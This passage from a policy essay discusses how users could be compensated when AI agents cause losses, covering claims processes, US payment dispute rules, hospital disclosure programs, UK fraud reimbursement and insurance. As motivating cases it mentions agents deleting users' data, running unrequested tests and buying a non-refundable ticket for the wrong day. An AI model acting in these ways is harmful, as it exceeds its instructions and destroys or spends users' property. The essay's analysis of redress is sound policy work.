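Bruno Lemos's claim would be harder to decide, because both the agent's unrequested tests and his project's settings contributed to the loss. A process that could only accept or reject claims would handle this badly, so the rules should allow for shared responsibility, perhaps by halving the payment.

A published scale would then set the remedy. The company should first restore any copy it can find. It might then pay, for example, recovery costs of up to $2,000 against receipts, $300 for the user's time, and another $500 if personal files can't be recovered. The American subscriber in the earlier example would get $392, with $92 for the drive and $300 for time. That is less than the full $632, but more than the cap in any of the contracts would allow. Someone who also lost irreplaceable photographs would get $892.

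When a company refuses a claim, it needs to give its reasons in writing, including what the agent did, what evidence the company looked at and which rule it applied. Railway would then have had to explain why a customer should bear the cost of a mistake by Railway's own agent.

The user should then be able to appeal to someone the company doesn't employ. British telecoms customers can now take an unresolved complaint to an independent dispute service after six weeks, down from eight, according to Seenit's *Telecoms customers can now escalate complaints sooner*. The Financial Ombudsman Service is free for bank customers. Its final decision binds the bank if the customer accepts it, and a customer who rejects it can still go to court. AI companies could pay an existing dispute service or set one up together. A body funded by several companies is less likely to worry about offending any one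 of them.

These requirements don't help much if the company can ignore its own procedure. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula et al., 2026), a study of how American states govern their own use of AI, distinguishes an institution's duties from rights that an affected person can invoke. North Carolina, for example, directs its agencies to notify people whom AI may affect, but does so in a document that expressly creates no enforceable right. An AI company could do the same by describing a generous claims process on a help page and reserving the right to depart from it. If it put the process in its terms of service, users could enforce it as a contract.

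The company should also publish quarterly results, including how many claims it received, how many it paid, how long they took and why it refused the rest. Britain's fraud figures show why. Frontier Economics found that firms reimbursed between 21% and 94% of their customers' losses, though some of the gap came from how they recorded claims. One firm rejected more than a quarter of claims because the customer hadn't been careful enough, while others never used that reason. An AI company could publish separate figures for claims that began with a public post, so that everyone could see whether those users were paid more for similar losses.

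### An agent that buys the wrong ticket

Suppose a user asks an agent to buy a refundable $400 plane ticket for Friday, and it buys a non-refundable ticket for Thursday. The user should try to cancel immediately, since US rules have long required airlines to offer either free cancellation within 24 hours or a free 24-hour hold on most direct bookings made at least a week before departure. If it is too late for that, the user will probably turn to their bank.

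If the bank treats the purchase as unauthorised, federal law limits the user's loss. The limit is typically $50 for a credit card and up to $500 for a debit card, provided the user tells the bank in time (DWT, *The Next AI Frontier*, 2025). A credit card holder would get at least $350 back.

The bank will probably treat a transfer made by an agent as authorised. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) explains that consumers who give an agent their payment credentials are presumed to have authorised its electronic transfers, even when the agent exceeds their instructions. The presumption lasts until they tell the bank they have withdrawn permission. It comes from Regulation E, the federal rule on debit cards and other electronic transfers from consumers' accounts.

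A user might reply that the rule was written for human helpers. Evotek's *Navigating Agentic Commerce* points out that the rule concerns access given to another "person", and it is unclear whether an AI agent is one. But winning that point might not help the user, because if the agent is only a tool, the bank can argue that the user made the purchase, just as if they had clicked the wrong date themselves.

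Regulation E also lets customers dispute an "incorrect" transfer, as Dickinson Bradshaw's *New Reg E Liability* (2026) notes. In this case the bank sent the right amount to the right airline, so the mistake was in the purchase rather than the transfer. The Center for Data Innovation's *Agentic Commerce Is Coming* (2026) concludes that the rule leaves consumers without their usual dispute rights when an agent orders the wrong item, and recommends that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau update it.

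Users who paid by credit card have a better chance of getting their money back. A purchase counts as authorised if whoever made it had actual, implied or apparent authority, which Goodwin thinks arguably covers an agent that exceeds its instructions. But cardholders can also dispute charges for goods or services that they did not accept or that the seller did not deliver as agreed. The user could argue that they rejected the Thursday ticket as soon as they saw it, and the airline would answer that it delivered what the agent ordered. If the user wins, the airline usually bears the loss, even though it did nothing wrong.

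| How the agent paid | Likely treatment under US rules | User's likely loss |
|---|---|---|
| Credit card | Authorised, but open to a dispute over acceptance or delivery | Nothing if the dispute succeeds, otherwise $400 |
| Debit card or ordinary bank transfer | Presumed authorised | $400 |
| Wire transfer | Binding if the bank followed the agreed security procedure in good faith | $400 |

If one of OpenAI's Dots agents buys a $400 ticket for the wrong day, OpenAI's terms refer the user to their bank or payment provider. The bank may reply that the user authorised the agent. Both responses are defensible, but together they leave the user without a refund.

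The card networks have concentrated on preventing disputes. According to Goodwin, Visa requires companies that offer agent payments to register, verify the user's instructions, enforce limits that match them and keep records of each transaction. Mastercard has issued rules or guidance on agent purchases. These measures should make wrong purchases rarer and easier to prove, but they do not guarantee the user a refund. Evotek's *Who Is Liable When AI Goes Shopping?* credits American Express with setting a new precedent on liability, so cardholders should check what their issuer offers.

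The user can still bring a claim against the company that runs the agent. Goodwin expects the outcome to depend on what the user said, what the agent understood and what records exist. Resolving those questions would take a lot of legal work for a loss as small as a plane ticket. In a September 2026 speech, Federal Reserve governor Christopher Waller named liability as one of the open problems of shopping by agents, according to Chargeflow.

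A claims process could settle this case in minutes. The instruction was for a refundable Friday ticket, the receipt is for a non-refundable Thursday one, and the loss is $400 minus any refund from the airline. Goodwin describes a harder case, in which the agent follows every instruction but books a connection that leaves an hour to clear customs and recheck bags, because the user never mentioned connection times. The company would need a published rule for cases the instructions don't cover, for example that it will pay if few reasonable travellers would have accepted the booking.

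### Hospitals that admitted their mistakes

Companies may fear, as hospitals did, that admitting mistakes and offering money will attract more claims. In 2001 the University of Michigan Health System began to investigate injuries promptly, tell patients when its care had been at fault, and offer compensation without waiting for a lawsuit. When it judged the care reasonable, it explained why and defended itself.

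*Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program* (Kachalia, Kaufman and colleagues, 2010) compares the hospital's records from 1995 to 2007, before and after the change. New claims fell 36%, from 7.03 to 4.52 a month per 100,000 patient encounters, and lawsuits fell 65%, from 2.13 to 0.75. The median time to resolve a claim fell from 1.36 years to 0.95, and the hospital spent less on compensation and lawyers.

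The study had no comparison group, and malpractice claims were falling across Michigan in its later years, so the whole drop can't be attributed to the programme. The University of Michigan Health System also employed its doctors and insured itself, so it could make an offer without persuading an outside insurer.

A later study, *Effects of a Communication-and-Resolution Program on Hospitals' Malpractice Claims and Costs* (Kachalia, Sands and colleagues, 2018), addressed the first of these problems by comparing four Massachusetts hospitals that adopted a similar approach with others that didn't. New claims and legal costs improved at some of the four, most other measures didn't change significantly, and none of the hospitals ended up worse off. There is therefore fairly good evidence that candour is affordable, though little evidence that it produces large savings.

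AI companies have less to gain from early offers than hospitals do, because few of their users can afford the kind of lawsuit that such an offer may avert. An AI company that adopted Michigan's approach would probably pay more than it does now, so the financial case would have to depend on customers' trust, or on pressure from regulators and courts.

### Careless users, false claims and the value of data

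People who expect compensation might stop making backups. Britain's banks raised a similar worry, that customers who expected reimbursement would pay strangers without checking. Frontier Economics found no evidence that customers had become less careful in the reimbursement scheme's first year, when banks rejected about 3% of claims by value for lack of caution. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because most people didn't know the scheme existed, and some firms said it was hard to reject claims even from customers they thought had been careless.

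A deductible would give users a reason to take care. Under the British scheme, banks may deduct an excess of up to £100, but not from vulnerable customers. For a $20 subscriber, $50 would probably be enough. A much larger deductible would eliminate most small claims, including the first Codex user's claim for an 80-euro drive.

A company could also fairly pay less to a user who refused a backup it offered. The tool would offer to take a snapshot before it turns on full-access mode, and explain in one sentence what refusing means. The company would then have a record of the choice, so nobody would need to argue about it later. This would work better than requiring users to have their own backup, because it would be harsh to refuse all payment to a beginner who had none, and someone with a perfect backup has little to claim for.

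False claims seem rare in the British scheme. Banks rejected 0.5% of claims by value as false, according to Frontier Economics, though a few banks suspected more false claims than they could prove. But a bank can see the payment in its own records, whereas an AI company may see only the deletion command. A fixed sum for a confirmed deletion, plus expenses backed by receipts, would leave little room for exaggeration.

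Fixed sums also avoid arguments over what data is worth, but they overpay someone who lost a folder of duplicates and badly underpay someone who lost a novel. Anyone with a large loss they can prove should be free to refuse the fixed sum and go to court instead, where the contract and the law would apply as they do now.

### Several companies and one claim

If an agent's tool, model and host belong to different companies, the user should have to deal with only one. Under Britain's fraud scheme, for example, the victim's bank pays the victim and recovers half from the bank that received the stolen money. Before the scheme, receiving banks seldom paid anything. Frontier Economics found that after it began, the five firms that had received the most fraud relative to their payments cut that fraud by between 52% and 94%.

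Part of that fall might have happened anyway, since unusually bad figures tend to improve. Overall, the value of this fraud was about 21% lower than in 2023. UK Finance, the banks' trade association, points out that its figures show a 19% rise in 2025. UK Finance counts cases by the date banks closed them, so its figures include older frauds. It also complains that banks pay for scams that mostly begin on websites and phone networks, whose owners pay victims nothing.

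For agents, the tool maker is the natural company to pay the user first, because the user has a contract with it and it decides which commands to run. It could then recover a share from the model provider or the host under rules agreed beforehand. An equal split would be cheap to administer but not always fair. Railway, for example, had no control over the PocketOS agent, but it chose to make deletions through its API take effect immediately. UK Finance's complaint would also apply, since a scheme that left out hosts or model providers would give them no reason to improve.

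### Small companies and insurance

The ordinary cost of such a scheme would be modest even for a start-up. Suppose a tool maker has 2,000 subscribers paying $240 a year, that one in 10,000 loses data each year, and that every claim costs the full $2,000 for recovery. It would pay an average of $400 a year out of revenue of $480,000. The larger danger is a faulty update that hits many people at once. If an update wiped files belonging to 5% of subscribers in a week, the claims would come to $200,000, or 42% of the year's revenue.

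Insurance is meant for rare, large losses, but much of the usual cover is a poor fit for harm caused by AI agents. Standard American general liability policies have excluded lost electronic data for about two decades. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, added optional exclusions for harm arising from generative AI, which reduce this cover further if an insurer adopts them. Insurance for technology companies' professional mistakes fits better, if the policy doesn't exclude AI.

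Specialist insurers have begun to cover losses caused by AI. In 2025 Armilla began offering cover, through insurers at Lloyd's of London, for losses when an AI system performs worse than expected. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that launched the same year, checks agents against its own safety standard and arranges insurance for those that pass. Both sell to businesses, so a family with a $20 subscription would benefit only if the tool's maker bought a policy and promised to pay its users' claims.

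Insurers face the start-up's problem on a larger scale, because one change to a popular model could cause losses at hundreds of tool makers on the same day. They can cap the total they will pay for a single event, but users may then receive only part of what they were promised. They can also charge less to companies that use a sandbox or take snapshots by default, which would give tool makers a financial reason to prevent deletions.

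A small company could have easier terms, such as a lower limit or more time to investigate. According to *Was sich 2027 bei Fluggastrechten in der EU ändert*, the EU's new refund rules for ticket sellers exempt the smallest agencies from some duties if they tell customers clearly at the start of the booking. A start-up could similarly warn users that it pays no compensation, so they could choose a competitor that does. Companies as large as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could hardly justify the same exemption.

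### What AI companies offer now

None of the companies whose agents deleted these users' data is known to run a formal claims process, though they have some parts of one. OpenAI's terms give a user and the company 60 days to settle a dispute before arbitration, but they set no criteria for paying. Anthropic's refunds for the HERMES.md billing error were close to how the British telecoms scheme works, but they were a one-time decision that later customers could not rely on.

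*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman et al., 2023) scored ten leading AI developers on 100 indicators, including whether they disclosed any way for users to obtain redress for harm. It found that none disclosed significant information about this. The average score in the December 2025 edition was about 41 out of 100, down from 58 the year before, though the scores aren't strictly comparable because the indicators had changed.

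An index like this records what companies disclose, so a company could satisfy the redress indicator with a web page that leads to an unanswered inbox. A stricter test would be whether companies disclose the figures British banks already report: the number of claims, the share of losses repaid, and how many claimants had an answer within five business days.
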